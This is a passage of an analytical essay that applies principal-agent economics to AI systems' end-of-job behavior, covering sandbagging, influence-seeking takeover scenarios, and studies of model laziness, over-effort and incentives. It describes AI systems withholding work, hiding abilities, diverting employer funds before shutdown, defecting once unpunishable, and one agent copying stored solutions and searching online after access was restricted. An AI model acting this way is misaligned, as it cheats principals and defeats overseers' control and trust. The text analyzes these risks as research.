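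Penalties that outlast the job also seem to matter, but the evidence is less clear. Ferraz and Finan found that second-term mayors were 4.9 percentage points more corrupt than first-term mayors in places without a local judge, but only 1.2 points more in places with one. The gap was almost 10 points in places without a local radio station or newspaper, compared with 1.4 points elsewhere. Their conclusion reverses this pattern, but their estimates and abstract agree. A judge can punish a mayor who has left office, so if lasting penalties deter theft, we would expect a smaller gap in places with a judge.

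But the gap also shrinks if first-term mayors steal more. In places with local media, corruption was about 5 points lower among second-term mayors and about 3 points higher among first-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan argue that a corrupt mayor has less reason to behave in his first term if voters will find out he is corrupt anyway, and that voters then remove him before he reaches a second. The same process could partly explain the result for judges, which is statistically weaker. Lasting penalties also do little if nobody detects the offense. Moore and colleagues say that organizations regularly fail to notice when insiders steal information, which may be why the threat of prison doesn't deter more insiders.

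For taking something to be worthwhile, someone who is leaving must also be able to use the gain afterward. An afternoon off is enjoyable right away, and money keeps its value, but a retiring programmer has little use for his employer's source code. A president loses the powers of his office when he leaves, which may be why many try to stay. Goal pursuit is different because the person doesn't need to be around when the goal is achieved. A mayor who wants a tram line for its own sake gets what she wanted even if the first tram runs years after she leaves. She may be more tempted to act in her last term than in any earlier one, since it is her last chance.

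### When private consumption and goals look the same

How people use what they take can sometimes reveal their motive. A mayor who spends health money on an apartment for himself is probably stealing for private consumption. But auditors may be unable to trace how the money was spent. A mayor could also steal to fund his party's next campaign, which might be goal pursuit if he believes in the party, or private consumption if he hopes it will find him a job.

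The employee who takes designs to start a business is just as hard to classify. According to Cyderes, insiders tend to steal things they worked on directly. The employee may want to get rich, or to see the product finished after the employer lost interest in it. The business would serve both aims, so the theft looks the same either way. A chief executive who raises research spending before retiring may likewise care about the company's future, or may want to be remembered as the one who built it.

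Counting presidents' attempts to stay in office can't show whether they were seeking personal gain or pursuing their political aims. A president who stays keeps his income and privileges, may be protected from prosecution, and can continue his program. He gets the personal benefits even if he sincerely thinks the country needs him.

Cases where the motives lead to different actions would be more informative. For example, a president might have to choose between handing power to an independent ally who shares his program and a loyal deputy who has no program. He should prefer the ally if he cares mostly about the program, and the deputy if he cares mostly about his own privileges and safety. If the deputy also shared the program, choosing him would reveal almost nothing about the president's motives, because both would lead to that choice.

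## What remains of last-period misbehavior if effort costs nothing?

If effort costs nothing, an agent has no reason to slack off in the last period to save itself trouble. But its reasons for taking things don't change, and it may still do bad work on purpose if it wants the task to fail. A small model with invented numbers helps show which kinds of misbehavior depend on effort cost.

### A model with two temptations

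Suppose an agent can misbehave in two ways. Shirking saves it the effort cost *c*, and taking gives it a benefit *b*. Whichever it does, the principal finds out with probability *p*. If the principal catches it shirking, the agent loses its position, and with it the continuation value *V*. If the principal catches it taking, it also suffers the penalty that outlasts the job, *S*. An agent that only weighs gains against expected losses will work if

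c ≤ pV,

and it will refrain from taking if

b ≤ p(V + S).

Let *c* be 2, *b* 5, *p* 0.5, *V* 12 and *S* 4.

| | Gain | Expected loss before the end | Expected loss in the last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirking | 2 | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| Taking | 5 | 0.5 × (12 + 4) = 8 | 0.5 × (0 + 4) = 2 |

Before the last period, the agent would lose more than it would gain from either kind of misbehavior, so it behaves. In the last period, either kind gives it a net gain because *V* is zero.

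Taking and shirking needn't start at the same time. Suppose *V* falls by 1 a month over the agent's final year. Taking becomes worthwhile once *V* is below 6, when the agent has five months left, and shirking becomes worthwhile once *V* is below 4, when it has three months left. A larger *S* could reverse the order.

Taking is also hard to deter in the last period. Even if the principal were certain to catch the agent, the agent would gain 5 and lose only 4. If the principal caught the agent half the time, the penalty would have to be at least 10.

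### Setting the effort cost to zero

If effort costs the agent nothing, *c* is zero, and the agent works as long as 0 ≤ pV, which is true even when *V* is zero. But *c* doesn't appear in the condition for taking, so in the last period the agent still takes something worth 5 at an expected cost of 2. This is the simplest form of premise 4, the argument's step from no effort cost to taking.

Free riding in teams disappears too. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarizes a model by the economist Bengt Holmström in which team members share what they produce, but each bears the cost of his own effort. Suppose four people share equally, and an extra hour of one member's work is worth 4 to the team and costs him 2. He gets back only 1, so he doesn't work the hour, although the team would gain overall if he did. If the hour cost him nothing, he would work it to get the 1.

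Hadfield and Koh (2025) come close to endorsing this part of the argument in *An Economy of AI Agents*. They observe that most people dislike work, whereas designers can "ostensibly" give AI agents reward functions that prevent shirking, so nobody would need to monitor the agents for it. They are more cautious later in the chapter, warning that AI systems may be harder for people to control because their workings are opaque and their goals may not match ours.

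The result is also fragile. When *c* and *V* are both zero, the agent gains nothing from either working or shirking. It works only because the condition uses "less than or equal to," which settles ties in the principal's favor. Any other motive, however slight, would decide its choice. A little pride in the work would lead it to do the job well, while a small gain from failure would lead it to do the job badly.

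Some bad work has no motive. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that problems with AI agents often come from a lack of competence, as when a customer service agent misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation. Poor instructions can also cause bad work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that closes customers' complaints without resolving them because someone told it to resolve them quickly. Neither failure depends on the job ending, so a principal should expect both from the first day.

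### An agent that wants the task to fail

So far the agent hasn't cared whether the task succeeds. Let *d* be what it gains if the task fails. It now does the work properly only if

c + d ≤ pV.

Suppose effort still costs nothing but *d* is 3. Before the last period, the agent expects to lose 6 by doing the job badly, so it does the job well. In the last period, it expects to lose nothing by doing the job badly, so it does. Its work gets worse at the same point as that of a worker for whom effort is costly.

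An agent whose effort costs nothing may still engage in *goal-driven withholding*, which means deliberately underperforming because success at the task would harm the agent's own goal. When an AI system does this by hiding an ability, researchers call it *sandbagging*. For example, a company might ask an AI system to prepare training data for its successor when the system has somehow acquired an aim that the successor won't share. Preparing good data would be no trouble, but it would defeat that aim.

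People do this as well, like the mayor who stays away from a meeting to deny a quorum to a plan she thinks harmful. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage*, Brehm and Gates study American bureaucrats and distinguish sabotaging a policy from shirking. The distinction matters because an official who invents legal obstacles to a program he detests may work longer hours than a colleague who carries it out.

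Withholding is easily mistaken for laziness. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) describe AI agents that hide their true abilities to avoid a user's goal as acting "lazy," although avoiding a goal has nothing to do with avoiding effort. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a related possibility, in which a robot that expects its designer to rewrite its reward function might withhold information to influence the rewriting and keep its current reward.

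A researcher can't distinguish these motives from records of how much work an agent does, because that amount depends only on the sum of *c* and *d*. An agent with an effort cost of 2 and no interest in failure behaves exactly like one with no effort cost and an interest in failure worth 2, no matter how much future either has left. To tell the motives apart, the researcher would have to change one quantity and hold the other fixed, for example by giving the agent an equally laborious task whose success doesn't threaten its goal. If the agent's last-period work improves, effort cost wasn't the cause of its misbehavior.

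An agent that wants the task to succeed has a negative *d*. With an effort cost of 2 and a *d* of −3, the agent does good work in the last period even if nobody is watching. This may partly explain why state legislators in their final term still vote on about 88% of roll calls.

An agent with its own projects might also neglect a task because the task takes time away from them. That loss would act like *c* in the model, even though it has nothing to do with fatigue. Whether real AI systems bear any such loss is a separate empirical question.

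### Which gains outlive the agent?

A retiring official can enjoy what he stole because his life goes on after his job. An AI system may stop running when its deployment ends, and then the size of *b* depends on the system's goal. The gain disappears if the goal was for the system itself to use or enjoy something, but it may survive, as the mayor's tram line would, if the goal was to make something happen in the world.

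Suppose a system wants a certain charity to have more money, and it can transfer its employer's funds to the charity a minute before it shuts down. A fine after the shutdown would not matter to the system, so *S* is zero, as is *V*. Only reversing the transfer would frustrate its goal. If the employer has a 50% chance of doing so, the expected gain falls from 5 to 2.5, which is still more than the system expects to lose.

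An agent with no goal beyond its task has a *b* of zero, since it has no use for anything it might take. If *c* and *d* are also zero, it has no reason to act differently as the end approaches. The argument's claim that taking remains therefore depends on a premise about goals that is missing from its list of premises. The fact that machines don't tire doesn't show that they want resources or influence.

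However, taking may help with the task itself. Kolt discusses an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An agent that cared only about this task might still use a password that nobody gave it if doing so led to more sales. But it would lose interest in the password when the task ended, unlike an agent with a goal of its own.

Kolt thinks the self-interest economists rely on in people is arguably absent in AI agents, citing Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's remark that "robots don't necessarily care about money." That is reassuring about *b*, but it also makes *S* hard to impose. One could design an AI agent to care about its own resources, so that a fine would hurt. Hadfield and Koh discuss making AI agents legal persons with assets that a court could seize, which might serve the same purpose. But Kolt also quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver,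 who objects that an AI program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else. In the model, taking something from an agent punishes it only if it values that thing, which also gives it a reason to steal more of it.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models the value an agent places on its future as a setting that governs its behavior. The claim is only that a system given information about its tenure, memory and role behaves as if it discounts the future, and that researchers can measure this. None of this requires an AI system to look forward to anything in the way a person does.

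### Where an AI system's own goals could come from

If designers choose what AI systems aim at, it isn't obvious why *b* or *d* should ever be above zero. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield remark that an agent that shared its designer's goal would seem to need no incentives. In their view, the problem is that the reward a designer writes down differs from what the designer wants.

In theory, the designer can always correct the reward. But once he has trained the system on it, the system and the designer may each do well by their own standard at the other's expense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such systems *weakly strategic*. They call a system *strongly strategic* if it might rewrite its own reward, manipulate people or evade being shut down. They describe their ideas about strongly strategic systems as more speculative because nobody knew whether these systems would ever exist.

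There may also be no single designer whose goal the system could share. A company usually buys a language model that someone else trained and then gives it a job. Phelps and Ranson (2023) argue that conflicts of interest are therefore likely even if every developer gets what they intended, because the people and systems involved have different values. In their simple online shopping task, agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives. Those systems are now old, and a shopping task is weak evidence about grabs for power, but the argument doesn't depend on those particular systems.

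Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also point to a restraint that people have and machines may lack. They borrow an example of a robot whose designer rewards it for moving boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A person paid by the box would walk around it, because she might otherwise have to pay for the vase, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel guilty. On her last day she no longer fears losing the job, but she might still have to pay, and she would feel just as guilty as on her first. So part of a person's *S* is internal and doesn't depend on anyone catching her. A robot that never tires is free of one human weakness, but it also lacks this internal restraint unless somebody has built in a substitute for guilt.

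These arguments apply to real AI systems only to the extent that the systems pursue goals consistently. Rauba and colleagues think that AI agents often fit economists' model of a rational agent better than people do, since developers explicitly train them to optimize an objective. Hadfield and Koh agree that AI agents are optimizers but say we can't be sure what they are optimizing, and they cite recent work that questions whether language models have stable preferences. An agent whose preferences changed from one conversation to the next would be unlikely to carry out a plan that depends on waiting for the last period.

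### Christiano's influence-seekers

The best-known account of AI systems that do wait is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It describes how training could unintentionally produce systems that seek influence. Developers search through a huge number of possible systems and keep those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because doing the job well is a good way to be given more influence.

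Christiano says he doesn't know how often this would happen. Influence-seekers could be common because many different goals would make influence useful, while the goal designers intended is much more specific. But developers change successful systems gradually, and a system might already be roughly doing the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to seek influence effectively. On balance, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

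Early on, the influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look harmless. A few may fail badly. An automated corporation, for example, might "just take the money and run." Later, people come to depend so heavily on automation that they couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. The influence-seeking systems then stop behaving well because, Christiano writes, "their incentives have changed."

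In the model, this is a last period even though there is no deadline and no contract has ended. *V* and *S* fall to zero because the principal can no longer reward or punish. This doesn't depend on effort cost. Good behavior beforehand is also weak evidence of good aims, much as a clean first term is weak evidence that a Brazilian mayor is honest.

### Hanson's appeal to the literature on agency

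The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's fear doesn't fit what economists know about agents. An agent whose actions are partly hidden can earn *agency rents*, which are gains beyond what the principal would have to pay if he could see everything. Hanson expects these rents to grow roughly in line with the size of the activity. Suppose an agent produces $100 of value and extracts $10 in rents. A more capable agent that produces $1,000 should then extract about $100, which leaves the principal with about $900 instead of $90. Hanson argues that Christiano is right only if rents and other losses grow so much faster than output that people end up worse off than without AI.

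Hanson says the literature hasn't found smarter agents to be more of a problem, all else equal. Economists usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, and their models typically produce modest rents. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable advisers. He therefore puts the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different. Even if they are right, he adds, it makes little sense to work on the problem long before anyone knows the details.

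A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's reply to Hanson, *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, pointed out that the reason nobody has found smarter agents to be more of a problem may be that nobody has modeled the question. Armstrong himself objected that the models assume someone can enforce contracts, which may not be true of very powerful AI. If nobody can enforce a penalty, neither *V* nor *S* has any effect.

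All else is also unlikely to be equal. Hanson himself lists hidden actions among the things that make agents harder to manage, and a smarter agent is probably better at hiding what it does. If greater skill lowers the chance of detection in the model from 0.5 to 0.2, the expected loss from taking well before the last period drops from 8 to 3.2, which is less than the gain of 5. The agent now takes things at once, although its wants have not changed. Christiano similarly says that attempts to suppress influence-seekers work only as long as the suppressor has some advantage in knowledge over them.

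### What agents extract and what they do with it

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined whether the literature on agency really conflicts with Christiano's story. They asked Christiano whether the story requires unusually high agency rents, and he said he didn't think so, because AI systems could extract ordinary rents for years, gradually build influence, and later use it against people.

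Their main point is that models of agency measure what agents extract but not what they do with it afterward. An employee might spend her earnings on a gun and shoot her employer. That would be terrible for the employer, but no economist would count it as agency rent. The small model in this section, where *b* is the agent's gain, has the same limitation. If a password is worth 5 to the agent, the agent's decision is the same whether the principal would lose 5 or be ruined.

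Carlier and Davidson don't conclude that rents are unimportant. If AI systems can extract very little, they probably won't gain much influence to misuse, and a system switched off after each job can't easily save what it gains. Rents could rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor, or fall because AI systems are easy to copy and the copies would compete with one another.

They do doubt that existing models can settle the question. They searched extensively and consulted specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Such models can't be used to estimate how likely an AI system is to do something catastrophic that nobody had thought of, because they exclude that possibility.

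Hanson answered that they had overstated his claim. He had said only that people who consider AI a radically different case should argue for that view, not that the literature was strong evidence against high rents. He also thought their criticism was too easy, since one can complain about the assumptions of any theory. Real principals are often unaware of things their agents could do, he argued, so if leaving this out had made the models fail, economists would have had every reason to include it. He thought anyone who believes it matters for AI should build a model that includes it.

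Carlier and Davidson replied that the economists they'd spoken to didn't expect to learn much from such models, because assuming that the principal has overlooked a disastrous action that benefits the agent almost immediately implies that the agent can cause a disaster. Hanson said that supply and demand is a simple model too, and a very useful one. Carlier and Davidson also discussed a different scenario, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a very powerful AI system takes its designers by surprise. They conceded that it involves unawareness on a very different scale from ordinary human cases, and that this departure from past experience counts against the scenario. But they thought the departure would follow fairly naturally if AI systems suddenly became far more intelligent than people.

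Hanson's request for explicit models is reasonable, and it is a useful challenge to anyone who predicts that AI systems will extract enormous rents. It is much less of a challenge to Christiano, because the systems in his scenario could extract modest rents for as long as people can punish them. Testing his scenario would require knowing what the systems want and whether they would still want it once nobody could stop them.

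## Do AI systems have anything like an effort cost?

Nobody has shown that AI systems avoid work because they bear an effort cost. But they do hand in short or incomplete work, and they sometimes do far more work than a task needs. So even if AI systems bear no effort cost (premise 3), their work may still be unreliable.

### Three causes of work that looks like shirking

Suppose a law firm asks an AI service to review 50 contracts. The firm gets careful notes on the first 30 and a single sentence on each of the last 20.

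The system might be avoiding the work. It would then have a positive *c* in the previous section's model, meaning that it would give up some chance of success to use fewer steps or less computation. Training that subtracted a little reward for every step could produce this preference, even if the system doesn't feel tired.

Training could also leave a system with a habit of stopping early. If developers penalized length, or if raters preferred short answers, the system might write short answers whatever is at stake. It would do so without weighing effort against reward, so there would be no effort cost *c* for a reward to outweigh.

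Or the system may have done all that was allowed by its operator, the company that runs the service and pays for the computing. The operator can save money by capping computation or by using a cheaper model than the client expects.

The law firm can't tell these causes apart by reading the notes, but each should produce a different pattern over time. A system that avoids work should do worse when it has nothing left to lose and better when more depends on the result. A habit should show as much on the first day as on the last, and clearer instructions may fix it better than a reward would. If the computing bill is the cause, the quality of the work should vary with the price of computing and with how much the operator wants to keep the client. No one in these cases wants the task to fail, whereas in goal-driven withholding the agent does.

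### Unfinished answers

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave long or many-part requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model. When asked for a 1,000-word essay on the economic effects of climate change, GPT-4o wrote 326 words and DeepSeek's model wrote 130. GPT-4o listed only five challenges in aligning AI with human values when the prompt asked for eight to ten. On a question about quantum mechanics, GPT-4o left out two of the five topics, and both models skipped Bell inequalities, which the prompt had named.

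Ma and Liu call this laziness, but their follow-up makes an effort cost look less likely. When they added an instruction to be as detailed and exhaustive as possible, GPT-4o's essay grew to 988 words and DeepSeek's to 712, so GPT-4o could write the full essay. The instruction didn't make writing take less effort or offer anything in return, so a system weighing effort against reward had no obvious new reason to comply. The comparison isn't clean, because Ma and Liu also raised the randomness of the models' output in the second condition. The instruction also didn't lengthen every response, since GPT-4o's list of challenges went from 299 words to 269.

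Ma and Liu suggest that training taught the models to be brief. Human raters may have marked down long-winded answers, or developers may have overcorrected after earlier models rambled. This is plausible, but they offer it only as a hypothesis and note that training can also push models toward long answers. Their study used only three prompts and models that are now old, so it can't show how common the behavior is today.

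Some omissions may be oversights. Ma and Liu cite a 2024 finding by Harada and colleagues that GPT-4o, when given ten instructions at once, followed all of them only about 15% of the time. A model that follows any single instruction 90% of the time, with independent errors, would follow all ten only about 35% of the time. Harada and colleagues got better results by having the model check its answer against the instructions and fix what it had missed. Such checking is more likely to help a model that loses track of instructions than one that avoids them.

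In another experiment, Ma and Liu gave models twelve facts to remember, then sent message after message containing 400 to 800 words of irrelevant text, a task that would have exhausted most people. GPT-4o still recalled all twelve facts correctly when they stopped at turn 142, and DeepSeek's model did so through turn 200. This is some evidence against anything like fatigue, although repeating twelve facts isn't hard, and the facts never left the models' context windows. The next section covers hurrying as a context window fills up, which would be a different problem.

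### Too much work on easy tasks

An agent that disliked effort would presumably do only what an easy task requires. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) describes an agent that spent several minutes replacing one icon on a web page. The agent had edited the same site many times, but it reread the icon library, browsed the site's files and analyzed the project's structure before changing two lines.

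Yin and Feng measure this sort of waste as the excess over the lowest cost that would have been enough:

waste = (actual cost − minimum cost) / minimum cost.

An agent with a score of 4 used five times as much effort as it needed to. In a simulator with 121 editing tasks, a policy that began with a small plan and widened it only after a failed check used 85% less effort than the most successful of the standard policies. But the policies were simulated, and some were designed to gather as much context as possible. The small-plan policy used 16% less effort than a policy that adapted its reading to the task. Yin and Feng also tested a live GPT-4o agent on a real software library and found that it read too much too, though the excess was smaller. They don't claim to have measured how much effort deployed agents waste.

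*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on real models. Many AI models now have an effort setting, which customers can raise to buy more computation. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol worked on software problems it could solve at any setting, raising the setting increased the average cost per task from $0.27 to $1.24 and the average number of model calls from 15 to 28.

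Sun and colleagues conclude that the setting works more like a fixed multiplier on computation than like a limit that an agent can stay under. They ran each agent task only once per setting, so results on individual tasks are noisy. Still, the rise in cost recurred across models and benchmarks. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a strong native effort cost, because an agent that wanted to save itself work could finish an easy job early, whatever setting the customer had paid for. A weak effort cost is still possible, since training for thoroughness might outweigh it.

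The study also shows how difficult it is to say what "effort" means for a language model. GPT-5.6 Luna, a related OpenAI model, made 5.4 calls per task at the low setting. With reasoning switched off, it made 21.5 and cost more than four times as much. Counting only its reasoning would suggest that it was making less effort, even though it took many more steps.

GPT-5.6 Sol copied answers far more often when it had more computation to spend, even though copying is usually a way to save work. Some of the software projects contained the official solution in their stored history, and the agent read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at the low computation setting and on 75.0% at a much higher one. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted the agent's network access. At the higher setting, it still tried to find answers online on 68.2% of tasks, and its success rate fell from 77.3%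 to 59.1%.

### Promises of money and threats to the job

If effort cost is limiting an agent's performance, raising the stakes should improve its work. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial Effort* with tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and counting the zeros in a table. They gave eight of these tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 20 times each. They promised $0.50 for each correct answer in some prompts, stated that there was no pay in others, and in some also told the model that it was a human participant.

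Average accuracy was between 68.1% and 68.6% in every condition. Belotti and colleagues infer that language models have "no effort margin to adjust" and in effect always perform as well as they can.

That goes further than the experiment does. Belotti and colleagues fixed the setting at "high" for models that can reason for longer or shorter, which left less room for the promise to make a difference. Sun and colleagues' results show that such models can vary their computation a great deal. Nobody paid the models, either, so the promise was only a sentence in a prompt. An agent with a real effort cost would also ignore the offer if it had no use for $0.50 or didn't believe it would be paid. The experiment therefore shows that promising money doesn't work, but doesn't establish the reason.

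The models got every addition right but counted the zeros correctly only 27.2% of the time. Belotti and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of language models at counting, though in a person the same pattern would suggest boredom, because counting zeros is easy and very dull. The models' accuracy also didn't drift from one attempt to the next, as a tired person's would, but each attempt was a separate call with no connection to the earlier ones, so this design couldn't have revealed tiredness.

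In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Jipu Su tried a prompt closer to the threat of dismissal. Su ran 240 trials in which two language models did 60 office tasks, such as finding a common slot in several calendars, under four conditions. In half of the trials, the prompt included the words "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success." With a cheap model and a single attempt, the success rate was 90.0% without this message and 86.7% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62).

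This is weak evidence, because the models nearly always succeeded at three of the four kinds of task, leaving much room for improvement only on the 15 scheduling tasks. On those, giving the high-value work to a stronger model, with more computation and a second try, raised success from 60% to 100%. So the cheap model's failures seem to have come from limited ability rather than a lack of motivation.

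Su's paper also contains a simulation that assumes an effort cost. Each simulated agent picks an effort level *e* between 0 and 1 and loses ½ × c × e², so the loss grows faster as effort rises. Agents with only a fixed prompt chose an average effort of 0.0001, while those under a full scheme of budgets, bonuses, audits and promotions chose 0.556.

These numbers come from Su's equations and aren't evidence about language models. The simulated agents slack because the equations give them an effort cost and very little to offset it. The equations also give a built-in preference for effort, but only to agents under the full scheme. With Su's parameter values, this preference alone would raise effort to 0.3, more than half of what the scheme appears to achieve.

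### A game that puts a price on helping

Models do respond when a task includes an explicit cost. Dane Malenfant tested this in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* with the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. Two agents must each choose from a set of options, one of which is unsafe. An agent can't find out which of its own options is unsafe, but its partner can.

Each agent has one working turn. It can answer a simple question of its own, which earns 0.35, or look up its partner's unsafe option, at a cost *k*, and then post a warning. After reading any warnings, each agent picks an option. It earns 0.15 if its own final choice is right and another 0.50 if both agents choose correctly.

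If both agents help, each gets 0.15 + 0.50 − *k*. If neither helps, each gets 0.35 for the question and will normally pick wrongly, because the option that looks best is the unsafe one. Helping is therefore better for the pair if *k* is below 0.30. An agent that considers only its own payoff would stop helping at a lower *k*. If its partner is going to warn it anyway, it gets 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 by answering its own question, so it does better by helping only if *k* is below 0.15.

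GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the hidden information 98.9% of the time when the cost of helping, *k*, was 0.15, 70.0% of the time at 0.30, and 4.4% of the time at 0.40. Because it still usually helped at 0.30, it seems to have followed the pair's interests more than its own. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 helped 100% of the time when *k* was 0, 45.6% at 0.30, and 13.3% at 0.40. Fable 5, also from Anthropic, helped 55.6% of the time when *k* was 0, 5.6% at 0.15, and never at 0.40.

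Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also helped less as the cost rose, with its rate of help falling from 76.7% to 3.3%. But it didn't earn anything from its own question instead, and a growing share of its answers broke the game's formatting rules, so the drop in help doesn't look like thrift.

A second experiment isolated the agent's own incentive. Malenfant replaced the partner with a script, so that the pair succeeded if the agent helped and failed if it didn't. The agent's own final choice was correct either way. The pair's success was worth 1 in total, and the agent received a share α of it. By helping, it gained α, but it paid *k* and gave up the 0.35 for its own question. Helping was therefore in its interest only if

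α > 0.35 + k.

At a cost of 0.10, for example, an agent needed more than 45% of the prize to gain by helping. With a 40% share, it would lose 0.05 by helping, although the pair would gain 0.55.

Each model made 3,015 of these decisions. Sol followed the formula closely. It never helped when helping would leave it 0.05 worse off, and always helped when helping would leave it 0.05 better off. Its switching point differed from the predicted one by an average of 0.013. Nemotron-3 Ultra, from Nvidia, was nearly as consistent.

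Fable, however, helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping left it worse off, and Opus in 46.3%. Both models understood the payoffs, since they answered every question about them correctly. In their written reasoning, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. Opus is particularly hard to describe as weighing costs, because it helped only 14.8% of the time when the loss was 0.05 and so must have helped more often at some larger losses.

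Malenfant's game shows that some models will drop useful work when someone attaches a penalty to it. It doesn't show that models have an effort cost of their own, because Malenfant wrote the cost into the payoffs as points, just as "effort" was only a number in the laboratory job with a known last round. A developer who penalizes an agent for every token or tool call could unintentionally produce the same effect. Checks that protect other people would be especially vulnerable, since the agent would bear the penalty and somebody else would benefit.

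Fable's results also count against a fixed native cost. Fable stopped helping early in one experiment but almost always helped at a loss in the other, so its willingness to help seems to depend heavily on the set-up. The second experiment gave the agent no future reward for helping, which makes it a little like a last period, yet Fable and Opus often helped anyway. In terms of the previous section's model, they behaved like agents with a negative *d*, which lose something if the task fails.

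Malenfant also used an automatic method to rewrite the models' instructions to raise their scores. Muse Spark's pairs then succeeded 100% of the time, up from 22.2%, while its rate of looking things up fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new instructions were to assume that the best-looking option was unsafe and take the next best, which happened to work in this version of the game. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke that pattern and to zero when he reversed it. Without the new instructions, the model had succeeded 89.1% and 100% of the time in those versions, respectively.

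Here, optimization clearly produced something that looks like shirking. The method changed the prompt, not the model, but training that rewards results could plausibly have a similar effect, leading an agent to skip a check because skipping it had always worked.

### Repetitive work and complaints about it

Some agents complain about tedious work. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026) told AI agents that each was "Worker C" on a four-person team and had to summarize a technical document according to a strict rubric. They varied whether agents had a light workload or had to revise their work repeatedly, whether the manager was friendly or curt, how the team shared rewards, and whether an agent that failed would face replacement (Gizmodo, *Even AI Agents Have Noticed the Proletarians Have Nothing to Lose but*, 2026). They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and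 Gemini 3 Pro, in 3,680 sessions according to the news aggregator Briefly.

Agents with the grinding workload expressed less faith in the system they worked under. Claude was the only one of the three to begin voicing support for redistribution and labor unions. In the tweets and opinion pieces that the agents wrote at the end of their work, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the words that best distinguished the overworked ones. Treatment and pay mattered much less. Marginal Revolution's *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that they found no big differences in attitudes based on either. Gizmodo doesn't give a separate result for the threat of replacement.

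These findings are about what the agents wrote when asked for their views. They don't show that repetitive work has an effort cost for an agent, or that an agent would do less of it to avoid that cost. An agent could write an angry opinion piece and still write a careful summary in the same session.

Hall, Imas and Nguyen point out that language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, much of it by people describing their jobs and their politics, and may act out those views in similar situations. They don't claim that the agents are conscious. If the agents are imitating people, their complaints are another product of training, but the imitation could still affect their work. A model that copies how people talk about bad jobs might also copy how they behave in them, including in their last week. The experiment also suggests one way such behavior could spread. When the researchers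 asked agents to write instructions for later agents doing the same job, the instructions almost always mentioned the working conditions.

### The operator's computing bill

Computation costs money, and whoever pays for it may want to use less of it. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) model a client who delegates a task and sees only the quality of the result. The agent chooses which language model to use and how many tokens to use, and pays for both. This agent could be a company that operates an AI service or a piece of software with its own account.

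The client pays the agent a share α of the value of the work. More tokens improve the work, but each one adds less than the one before, and no amount of computation gets a model past its ceiling *M*. The agent's profit from spending *x* tokens is

α × M × (1 − e^(−gx)) − c × x,

where *g* is how quickly the model approaches its ceiling and *c* is the price of a token. This *c* does the same job as effort cost in the earlier models, except that it is an actual bill.

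The first token is worth buying only if the agent's share, α, is greater than c / (M × g), so an agent with a smaller share spends nothing. Above that threshold, the agent spends more as its share grows, and at some point it may be worth switching to a better, more expensive model.

As an invented example, suppose one model can reach at most 60% accuracy, and each thousand tokens it uses carries a penalty equivalent to 3 percentage points of accuracy. A better model can reach 90%, but its penalty is 9 points per thousand tokens. Each additional thousand tokens closes about 63% of the gap between either model's current accuracy and its maximum.

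| Operator's share of the value | What the operator does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | Spends nothing | 0% |
| 5% to about 42% | Uses the cheap model | Rises to about 53% |
| Above about 42% | Uses the better model | Starts at about 68% |

In this example, a client who offers 41% gets noticeably worse work than one who offers 43%, and can't see why. The client does best by paying just enough to trigger the switch away from the cheap model. She then keeps about 40 points of value, compared with 36 under the best contract that leaves the cheap model in use.

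Sreenivas and Larson fitted their model to real language models answering mathematics and general knowledge questions. Simple learning programs, playing both the client and the agent, ended up close to the contracts and choices the theory predicts. This supports the arithmetic, but it isn't evidence that companies selling AI services skimp in this way.

Charging by the token creates a different incentive. Sreenivas and Larson note that an agent paid this way gains by being long-winded and overthinking simple problems, and can still save money by secretly using a cheaper model. Sun and colleagues add that customers usually can't tell whether the extra computation was necessary, even after the job succeeds. So computing costs could lead the same AI system to do too little work under one contract and too much under another.

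The model covers a single task. An operator that hopes to renew a contract also has a continuation value to protect, but it may move the client's work to a cheaper AI model once it knows the client is leaving. The law firm would then see its contract reviews get worse in the final month, just as it might with a human reviewer who had stopped caring. The AI system would have no effort cost and might have no information about the contract's end. The operator would be shirking, and the firm wouldn't discover this by examining the AI system's motives.

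## What do AI systems do when an interaction is about to end?

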